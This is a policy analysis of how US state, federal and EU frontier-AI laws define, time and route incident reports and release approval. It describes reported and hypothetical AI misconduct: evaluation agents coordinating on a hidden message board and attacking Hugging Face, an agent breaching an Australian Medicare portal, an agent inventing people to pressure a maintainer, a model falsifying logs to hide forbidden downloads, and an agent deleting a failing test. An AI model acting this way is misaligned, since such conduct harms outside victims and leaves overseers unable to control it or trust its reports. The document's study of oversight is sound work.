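The idea predates both companies' plans. A December 2024 Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited the release of risky models, according to the AGORA database of AI laws (*Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

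### The bans that California and New York dropped

Legislators in California and New York both passed bills that banned dangerous releases without requiring developers to apply for permission. California's SB 1047, which Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess a model before commercial or public use. They could not have released it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm," such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued them for violations.

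SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the requirement to publish safety plans but dropped the ban, the shutdown requirement and the audits.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 similarly banned any release that would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Gov. Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

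An advantage of this kind of ban is that no company has to wait for a government office. But a developer would learn what "unreasonable" meant only when a court ruled on it, possibly after the harm had happened.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the July FRONTIER bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In effect, a verifier would estimate the benefits and the probability and loss of each possible catastrophe, multiply each probability by its loss, and check that the benefits exceed the total.

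Suppose Cedar's model will bring its users $2 billion in benefits over a year, and a biological attack would do $200 billion in harm, counting deaths as well as damage. The model would cause such an attack only if a group that could succeed with the model's help made the attempt and got that help past the filters.

Testers can estimate the chance of getting past the filters. A group that tries 100 times has about a 95 percent chance with Cedar's current filters. If Cedar improved its filters until only one attempt in 1,000 worked, the group's chance would fall to about 10 percent. Nobody can measure how likely such a group is to try, because there is no record of comparable attacks.

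| Assumed chance per year that such a group tries | Expected harm with current filters | Expected harm with better filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $19 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 200 | $950 million | $95 million |
| 1 in 50 | $3.8 billion | $380 million |

If the benefits are $2 billion, Cedar's current filters pass under the first two estimates and fail under the third. It would take a long time to learn from experience which estimate is right. Even if the true chance of an attempt were 1 in 50 each year, there would be about a 13 percent chance of seeing none in a century.

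The middle estimate shows a problem with the rule. Better filters would reduce expected harm by about $855 million a year, but the rule would not require them even if they cost only $10 million, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. In an ordinary negligence case, a court might ask whether a precaution costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. By that standard, Cedar should improve its filters whichever of the three estimates is used.

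The standard also permits more risk from a more useful model. If the benefits were $20 billion, Cedar's current filters would pass under every estimate. Similarly, people accept worse side effects from a drug that cures cancer than from one for headaches. But the bill doesn't specify which alternative the model's benefits should be compared with. If customers could get nearly the same help from an older, safer model, the new one would add much less than $2 billion.

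A fixed threshold would avoid most of these disputes. Officials might allow a release only if no more than one attempt in 1,000 gets past the filters. Cedar's model fails that test today and would pass with the better filters. A verifier wouldn't have to guess how many people are planning attacks. Confirming that the model passes would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them blocked.

Whoever sets the threshold still has to make that guess, though, and apply it to every model. A fixed threshold also ignores benefits, so it could bar a model that speeds up vaccine research from the market for narrowly missing the limit. And it works only for harms that testers can measure. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress toward improving themselves. Legislators could reasonably set fixed thresholds for the harms that testers can measure, and use the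 benefit comparison when a developer asks for an exception.

### Whether release should need approval

The main argument for requiring approval is that it lets officials act before any harm occurs. Publication and lawsuits leave the model on sale in the meantime. Khan considers this the weakest point in OpenAI's plan, since liability would not undo a biological attack.

Requiring approval also puts competitors on equal terms. If Birch holds its model back for two months to fix a fault, and Cedar publishes an explanation and releases a similar model with the same fault, Birch loses customers for being careful. OpenAI's blueprint says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab," but it would leave the decision about each release to the company that profits from it.

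Opponents object to the delay. Biometric Update reports that the White House warns heavy regulation could slow innovation and make the United States less competitive with China. If Cedar's model is worth $2 billion a year to its users, a 60-day review would cost them about $330 million.

Reviews delay every model but prevent harm only when they lead to a change. If every model were like Cedar's and the better filters worked for a year, reviews would need to lead to such a fix in about two out of five models to be worth the wait, based on the middle estimate. Based on the highest estimate, one in ten would be enough. Reviewers could shorten the delay by starting before the developer had finished its own tests.

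The government's testing center, CAISI, would struggle to review every frontier model. Now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear political influence on its findings. If an administration had the power to approve models, it could hurt a company it disliked by not answering its application.

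If a model can't go on sale until an understaffed agency acts, even after the agency's deadline has passed, the backlog becomes an unannounced moratorium. OpenAI's and Gottheimer's plans avoid that by letting the developer proceed, but untested models can then go on sale whenever there is a backlog. Khan's limited extension is a better default than either rule if Congress also pays for enough testers to clear the backlog.

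Critics also argue that the tests are too weak to justify an approval requirement. This objection applies less to a power to block, because today's tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Officials could therefore more easily defend blocking a model that failed than certifying one that passed. A company whose model was blocked could still argue in court about how the testers had counted cheating or whether their simulated network was realistic. A power to block would also let through dangerous models whose faults the tests had missed.

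## Which events trigger an incident protocol

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights to the state only if the theft results in death or injury. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the theft even if nobody was harmed. Both texts call the event a "critical safety incident" and share most of their wording, but the federal text omits the condition about injury.

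Legislators can choose among four kinds of trigger. They can require a report after harm, such as deaths or a long blackout, or after a failure of security or control that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a theft of model weights. Some legislators go further and cover near misses, in which only luck prevented serious harm. A developer may also have to file a report when it discovers a dangerous ability in a model, before anything has gone wrong.

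### What each text covers

| Text | Harm | Security or control failure without harm | Near miss | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from access to weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk | Only a model's deception of its developer | No | No |
| RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | Appears to match SB 53 | Appears to match SB 53 | No | No |
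| EU AI Act (in force) | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Not in the act; the voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Unauthorized access to weights; loss of control; deception of the developer | No | No |
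| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill, June 2026) | No separate category | Evading oversight; resisting shutdown; seeking unauthorized access; theft or credible attempted theft of weights | Yes | Hacking, weapons and AI research |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill, July 2026) | Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage | Sabotage of a shutdown instruction; hiding from monitoring; loss of control | No | No |

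The enacted text of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four types of critical safety incident. Unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model each count if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a materialized catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) also counts. The fourth type, a model's deception of its own developer, is the only one that can count without any harm.

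Oddly, under these rules a developer must report a model that escapes control and breaks one person's arm, but apparently need not report one that escapes and does $900 million in damage to banks, unless someone is injured or the model also deceived the company.

It is also unclear when a catastrophic risk has materialized. Suppose a model helps a group release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and 30 people die. The developer could argue that no catastrophe happened, since the law's threshold is more than 50 people. The attorney general could reply that the risk did materialize but fewer people died than might have. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem because it uses the same wording.

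New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the act aligns some key definitions with California's. These appear to include the list of critical safety incidents. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader trigger. It covered stolen weights, failed controls and models acting without a user's request, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

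The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of several listed harms. A theft of model weights therefore does not qualify until it leads to one of those harms. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside machine.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists model behaviors, security breaches and model abilities as triggers, but has no category for harm as such. If a model gave a hospital wrong dosages and patients died, the developer might not have to report it unless the Commerce Department had added such events by regulation.

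### When a developer has lost control

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control when it can no longer stop or direct the model. On a broad reading, the developer loses control whenever the model gets outside the limits the developer set, even if an engineer switches the model off a minute later.

The choice of reading matters less in California, where loss of control counts only if someone is injured. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could determine whether a developer must report every escape from a test environment. The broad reading seems workable under the Act because California officials have cited dozens of recent escapes, and a federal office could read that many reports.

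The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which, outside of testing, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without authorization, undermines a shutdown mechanism, or gains access to its own weights.

The examples are sensible, but the definition isn't limited to them. Suppose a customer asks a programming agent to fix some software, and the agent deletes the test that the software was failing. The agent has arguably pursued a goal nobody intended, which is to pass the tests whether or not the software works. Even if this happened very rarely, a widely used model could produce many loss-of-control scenarios every day.

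An incident is better defined by facts an investigator can find in the logs than by the model's goal, which people may never agree on. These facts include whether the model used a system without permission, changed its own permissions, or kept running after a command to stop.

### Deception and the exception for tests

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. A model that falsifies a log so that engineers won't notice a forbidden download would surely qualify. If a model never runs its code and wrongly reports that the code works, it has misled its developer but probably not subverted any monitoring.

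The model also has to deceive the developer itself. An agent in AISI's July runs invented people to pressure a software maintainer, but the maintainer was an outsider, so that deception alone would not count under either text. Moran's bill is broader, covering attempts to deceive "evaluators or operators" and attempts to gain unauthorized access to systems, so it would probably cover this incident.

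SB 53 and the three federal bills all make some exception for tests, but the exceptions differ greatly. A tester who tries to get a model to lie should not have to file an incident report each time it does.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exempt deception only in a test that aims to elicit it. If a model deceives its developer during a hacking test, the exception doesn't apply, because the testers were looking for something else. This is a good rule because deception that nobody set out to provoke is better evidence of how the model will behave in use.

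Moran's bill exempts a model's attempts to evade oversight only if the test alone elicited the behavior, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. The last condition nearly cancels the exemption, because testers usually want to learn how a model would behave in deployment. The more realistic the test, the harder it is for the developer to claim the exemption.

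The AI Kill Switch Act has the widest exception, excluding anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing." The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment but does not define other structured testing. Read literally, the exception might apply even if a model got out of a test and caused ten deaths. Congress could fix this by exempting only behavior that affects nobody outside the test.

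Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, deception counts as an incident only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk," and neither text gives a baseline for measuring the increase. A rise from one in a million to two in a million doubles the chance of a catastrophe but leaves it tiny. A rise from 10 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,000 adds 1,000 times as much risk, even though the chance grows by only a tenth.

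A developer might use its own earlier assessment as the baseline. If it had already assumed that the model might deceive its engineers, an actual deception might not change its estimate of the risk, so a more pessimistic developer would have less to report. Because the developer also makes this judgment first, officials may never hear about a deception it considers immaterial. It would be simpler to require a report whenever a model evades monitoring outside a test of that behavior, and let officials decide how much the risk has grown.

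### What the developer has to know

Each US text also specifies what a developer must know before the reporting deadline starts. Under SB 53, the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and under the AI Kill Switch Act, it starts when the developer becomes aware of it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), which describes New York's law before its final amendment, says the deadline there starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A company could delay that determination, and therefore the deadline, by continuing to investigate.

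The FRONTIER Act's deadline runs from when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if its lawyers haven't yet agreed that those facts amount to an incident. Moran's bill applies when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has happened, which seems to require that someone at the company has actually formed that belief.

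None of these tests clearly covers a developer that should have known about an incident but didn't. A company that keeps poor records will discover few incidents and so have few to report. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing in July, and a less careful organization might not have noticed at all.

Lawmakers could remove this incentive not to look for incidents by holding developers to what a reasonably careful company would have noticed. The drawback is that after a disaster, almost any odd log entry can look like a warning. It may be fairer to require developers to monitor their models and to penalize failure to monitor separately from failure to report.

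### Near misses and dangerous abilities

Moran's bill treats an event as reportable if serious harm or another listed incident was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. The event must also have been capable of posing a serious risk to national security or public safety. The bill's examples of factors unrelated to safeguards are a third party's conduct and a user's lack of ability or intent. In AISI's runs, the human reviewer who refused the malicious code was that kind of third party.

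A developer would not have to report an event as a near miss if its own safeguards had stopped it. This excludes the huge number of requests that filters block every day, but it also loses useful information. Suppose a developer has five independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. About one attack in 100,000 would get past all five, and about nine in 100,000 would get past the first four and be stopped by the last. Officials would not hear about any of those nine as near misses, although only one safeguard kept each from succeeding.

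The bill would require developers to report model abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Developers would usually discover these abilities through testing, so a test result could trigger the incident protocol before anyone misused the model.

The deadline applies once reportable activity "has occurred," which is awkward wording for an ability, since an ability doesn't occur on a particular day. Presumably the time starts when the developer sees the test results. It is also unclear whether a developer that has reported a model's hacking ability must report again when an update somewhat improves it.

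For AI research, the bill covers a model that has shown "when unprompted" that it can materially speed up or automate the work. Engineers normally tell a model what to do, so a model that did most of a laboratory's research on request might never meet this condition. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes the trigger more broadly, as evidence that a model can speed up AI development autonomously, which a model could show while working on an assignment.

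The FRONTIER Act does not treat a dangerous ability as a critical safety incident. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) says that large developers would report catastrophic risk arising from their models. The bill's text creates a channel for such reports but requires developers to use it only for periodic summaries of risks from internal use. A developer would not have to report through this channel just because a researcher found a new weapons-related ability in a released model.

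### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems, which had taken place from July 11 to July 13. Four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them. The agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

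A short independent investigation published by METR on August 26 found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone died or was injured. The table applies each definition to the event as if the text had been in force and had covered OpenAI and the model involved.

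| Text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguable | Without an injury or a catastrophe, only the deception clause could apply |
| RAISE Act | Arguable | Same as SB 53, if the definitions match |
| EU AI Act | Arguable | The break-in would have to amount to serious harm to property or another listed result; the voluntary code gives a stronger basis for a report |
| FRONTIER Act | Reportable on the broad reading of "loss of control" | The agents attacked an outside company; the bill requires no harm and has no test exception for loss of control |
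| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reportable | The agents gained unauthorized access to a real company's systems, and the test exception probably fails |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Arguable | The agents pursued an unintended goal, but they were taking part in a structured test |

SB 53 was already in force in July, and the dispute under it would be over whether the agents' use of the message board counted as deception. California could argue that the agents used a hidden channel to get around OpenAI's controls, and that an attack by 700 agents clearly shows an increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that using an unauthorized message board does not amount to deceiving anyone. Both positions are reasonable, which is a poor result for an incident this serious.

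Moran's test exception would probably not apply because the evaluation was meant to elicit hacking inside a test, but the agents attacked a real company. It would also be hard to argue that the behavior revealed nothing about how similar agents might act in deployment.

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the AI Kill Switch Act to the incident. But the bill's text has a drafting date of July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why its test exception fits the case so badly. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act is dated July 22, two days after OpenAI identified its agents.

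The incident also shows how the knowledge standard can affect when a deadline begins. OpenAI's deadline would most likely have begun on July 20 under any of the US texts, unless its staff had learned enough facts earlier. Under a standard based on what a careful developer would have noticed, it might have begun during the attack.

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too, and New York's will do the same, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. The FRONTIER Act has a similar provision. A victim's report could reach officials days before the developer's, although the victim may not know that an AI model was involved or whose model it was.

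In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act because of the incident (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A containment rule could also make the reporting trigger clearer. If developers had to record the boundaries of each test in advance, "loss of control" could include any case in which a model crossed those boundaries.

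### Too few reports or too many

When the reporting threshold is high, as in California, officials may not learn of a problem until people are hurt. Only the developer would know about earlier failures that showed which safeguards were weak.

A low trigger can also fail, by producing more reports than officials can investigate. Suppose they have time to investigate 200 reports a year, and the year's events include ten serious warnings. A high trigger produces 150 reports, which include five of the warnings, and officials find all five. A low trigger produces 4,000 reports, which include all ten. If officials choose 200 of those at random, they will find half a warning on average. To match the high trigger, they would have to be ten times better than chance at choosing the reports that contain warnings.

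The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every report from a frontier developer, while reviewing reports from the public would be optional. If developers reported thousands of trivial events as a precaution, the Under Secretary's staff would have to read them all.

The United States has had a similar dispute over cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in March 2022, requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report substantial cyber incidents. Congress left much of the definition of a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but it excluded near misses, meaning events that endanger a computer system without compromising it.

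CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would have covered about 316,000 organizations and produced around 210,000 reports through 2033, by the agency's estimate. Trade groups objected that the definition was too broad and would take security staff away from dealing with attacks. Some members of Congress said CISA had gone further than they intended. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule, so companies still had no duty to report under the act three and a half years after it passed.

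Frontier AI laws cover far fewer companies, so the number of developers is unlikely to overwhelm anyone. The risk comes from vague definitions that turn common, minor failures into incidents. The cyber dispute also shows the danger of leaving the central definition to a regulator. Moran's bill directs Commerce to minimize "unnecessary ambiguity, duplication, and undue reporting burden," but Commerce would also decide which models the duty covers, and a long dispute over that decision could delay every report.

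The number of reports will be hard to interpret whichever events trigger them. A fall in reports could mean that developers have built models that don't try to escape, or that models have learned to avoid detection, a worry METR raised about GPT-5.6 Sol's successors.

Legislation should probably keep the trigger low and require less information about minor events. A developer would file an individual report if a model acted on an outsider's systems or resisted a command to stop, or if someone gained unauthorized access to its weights. The developer would report minor escapes, and attacks that only the last safeguard stopped, as periodic totals with a few examples. Officials could ask for the full record of anything that looked unusual. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries could include these totals, though Congress would have to extend the summary requirement to small developers.

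### Adding near misses and critical infrastructure

Proposals from November 2026 would add near misses and critical-infrastructure events to the incidents that developers must report. Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which so far exists only as a summary, would also expand incident reporting. The effect of these additions will depend heavily on their wording.

Moran's definition of a near miss is a reasonable start because it excludes routine blocked requests. Drafters could add cases in which several safeguards failed and one held. They would also need to decide how likely the harm must have been. "Reasonably likely" is a high standard for a catastrophe, since an event with a 5 percent chance of killing thousands of people is alarming but arguably doesn't meet it.

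SB 53, the EU AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act treat disruptions of critical infrastructure differently. Suppose a model that helps run a city's water system disobeys instructions and shuts down the main pumps for three hours, but nobody is hurt. SB 53 would require a report only if the event involved an injury or a qualifying deception. The EU AI Act would not cover the disruption because it must be both serious and irreversible, and the operator can restart the pumps. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover the event because its examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in a critical-infrastructure setting.

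A trigger based on how long an outage lasts or how many people it affects would be easier to apply. Drafters could, for example, require a report if a model's action interrupted an essential service for more than 10,000 people, however quickly the operator restored it.

But the developer may be the last to hear about such an event. The water company would see the pumps stop, but it might not tell the developer for weeks, or it might blame an ordinary software fault. A trigger that applies only to developers will miss many of these cases unless the law also requires operators to report a model's suspected role.

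## Deadlines, recipients and contents of an incident report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. From January 1, 2027, New York will allow 72 hours. The two states define an incident in nearly the same way, so a company that operates in both will usually have to meet New York's deadline. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that federal drafters have also shortened the deadline, from 15 days in the Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it.

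| Text | Ordinary deadline | What starts it | Urgent cases | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | 72 hours | A determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
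| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill, June 2026) | 7 days | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Shorter deadline that Commerce would set | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness that the model was involved | No separate rule | EU AI Office |

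The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." Companies that sign the code of practice agree to send a first report within two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm. The deadline is presumably longer for a death than for a disruption such as a blackout because a blackout can spread while officials wait, and because it can take longer to establish that a model contributed to someone's death.

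China has much shorter deadlines for cyber incidents in general. Under national rules that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report an incident above a set severity, and most other network operators have four hours. The rules apply to whoever runs the affected network, whether or not AI played a part. An operator can usually tell within an hour that its own system is down, but an AI developer may need days to work out what its model did on someone else's system.

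### When the clock starts

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer at Cedar, the fictional retailer with its own frontier model, finds that the model has falsified log entries to hide downloads that its instructions prohibited. Deception counts as an incident only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Cedar's lawyers and safety staff spend the week arguing about whether this deception does, and at 09:00 on Friday, March 5, they decide that the event is reportable.

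A 72-hour deadline counted from the engineer's discovery falls at 09:00 on Thursday, March 4, a day before Cedar reaches its decision. The deadline moves to 09:00 on Monday, March 8 if it is counted from the decision.

Under the final text of New York's law, according to IRMI, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Berman and Oberfield's early account of the law mentioned only the determination, which is the later starting point.

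No court has interpreted the clause yet, but the better reading is that the clock starts at whichever point comes first. Cedar might argue that "or" lets it choose the later date. The second starting point would then have no effect, because a company could always avoid it by delaying its decision. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also supports the earlier date, since it describes a duty to report any time a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Cedar's deadline is therefore March 4, if Monday's facts were sufficient.

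The facts known on Monday may not have been sufficient. If the engineer saw only an odd log entry, and colleagues confirmed at 09:00 on Wednesday that the model had written it to mislead them, Cedar would have until 09:00 on Saturday, March 6, because weekends count toward the deadline. A careful company would keep a dated record of what its staff knew, because a dispute over whether a report was late will depend on it.

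The determination clause still matters when a company acts on thin evidence. If Cedar had declared an incident on Monday because of a hunch, the reporting period would have started that day, even if a court later found the facts too weak to support a reasonable belief.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Cedar's deadline would also be March 4, because the bill includes only the facts-based starting point. Under SB 53, it would be March 16 if Cedar discovered the incident on Monday, or March 20 if discovery requires recognizing the event as an incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give Cedar until March 8 or March 12, depending on whether the engineer's belief counts as the company's.

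The 24-hour deadline may start earlier under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act than under the California and New York laws. Suppose Cedar learns on Wednesday that one of the hidden downloads disabled the emergency stops on its warehouse robots. In California and New York, the 24 hours begin when the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so Cedar would have until Thursday. In the House text, they begin when the developer "discovers a critical safety incident that poses" such a risk. Read strictly, that could start the 24 hours when Cedar discovered the incident on Monday and put the deadline on Tuesday, before anyone at Cedar knew about the robots.

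More seriously, a developer could read the FRONTIER Act as requiring it to report the most urgent incidents to the police but not to Commerce, the department that would have the power to suspend a model. This is because the 72-hour duty to tell the Under Secretary applies "except as provided in" the 24-hour rule, which mentions only law enforcement. In New York, a developer that has told the police must still report to the state's AI office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Congress could fix its version by adding a similar requirement.

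### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an agent running on an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It also read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

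OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on September 15, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defense, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on September 19.

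Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public that week and criticized OpenAI for the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also ordered an inquiry into why government systems had not detected the intrusion themselves.

The table assumes that each text was in force and covered the model, and that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12, the latest possible date. The deadlines might therefore have been earlier.

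| Text | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Deadline if so |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not: no known injury, and no known deception of OpenAI | August 27 |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reasons | August 15 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, on the broad reading of "loss of control" | August 15 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes: the agent gained unauthorized access to a system | August 19 |
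| EU code of practice | Arguable: the intrusion might be a serious cybersecurity breach | August 17 |

OpenAI described the work as an internal evaluation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. That would not have excused OpenAI from reporting under the AI Incident Reporting Act, because the Act exempts only tests designed to elicit the behavior in question, and this agent's task was to look up health spending.

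A shorter reporting deadline would have removed only part of the 84-day delay reported in headlines. About 55 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and another 29 before it sent the email. A 72-hour deadline could have cut the delay by up to 26 days, a seven-day deadline by up to 22, and California's 15-day deadline by up to 14. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, and a reporting deadline starts only after someone has noticed.

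None of the US texts expressly requires the developer to tell the victim. OpenAI would have reported to an office in California, New York or Washington, and Services Australia would have learned of the breach only if that office passed the report on. California's statute allows reports to be forwarded to the state's Legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but it doesn't list foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities," which might include an Australian agency. A simple addition would require developers to warn the owner of any outside system their model has entered, by the same deadline as the official report.

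OpenAI's own policy did not fill the gap. On September 16, the company published a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior by its models, along with six reports, none about Medicare. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track," with a first notice "as soon as possible." There can be good reasons to delay publication, such as an unpatched flaw, but they don't apply to a private warning to the organization that has to patch it.

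Australia now plans to make notification mandatory. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to disclose rogue behavior immediately. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November announcement, uses the word "rapidly" instead and notes that there is no draft legislation. Unless the law defines "immediately", a company can argue that it was still checking its facts, even though the word sounds stricter than 72 hours.

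OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The inquiry went further and recommended placing independent experts inside the leading companies to report incidents themselves. An expert at OpenAI with access to the August review could have alerted the Australian government without waiting for the company to decide whether to report.

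### Who receives the report

California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. This makes sense if the main purpose is to get help to people in danger. But the office has no particular expertise in AI, and some incidents, such as a model falsifying its logs, don't require an emergency response.

New York chose its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, to receive incident reports. The department has for years required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it knows how companies behave under such a deadline. Its new AI office will also write rules and charge developers fees to fund its work. An office that handles only frontier AI can build expertise, although it may receive very few reports to learn from.

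The Commerce Department already has CAISI, whose testers could try to reproduce a reported failure. The FRONTIER Act would instead send reports to a new Under Secretary, who would have 180 days after enactment to set up a reporting channel. The EU's AI Office both receives reports about general-purpose models and enforces the rules for them. It can therefore act on the reports, but developers may be less candid with an office that can punish them.

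*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists policy goal as one of seven dimensions on which these systems differ. The goal largely determines who should receive the reports. An emergency office suits a system meant to contain harm, and a technical body suits one meant to learn from failures. A legislature that wants both could let developers file once and have the recipient send a copy to the other office the same day.

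The laws are much stricter about when developers must send reports than about when officials must read them. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all require the recipient to review every developer's report, but none sets a deadline for the review. In Australia, more than five days passed between OpenAI's email and the shutdown of the portal. The delay was partly excusable because the inbox was open to the public and attracted hoaxes. A dedicated channel for registered developers would reduce such delays, especially if someone had to acknowledge each report within a few hours. The three texts require a reporting mechanism that the public may also use, so staff would need to separate developers' reports from the rest.

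The U.S. House text of the AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to inform congressional leaders of any report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Rep. Moran's press release, in the Gladewater Mirror, says the 48-hour rule also covers evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously, but the bill has no such category. Commerce would have 30 days to tell Congress about supplemental reports. It does not appear to have to tell Congress about an ordinary first report that is never supplemented.

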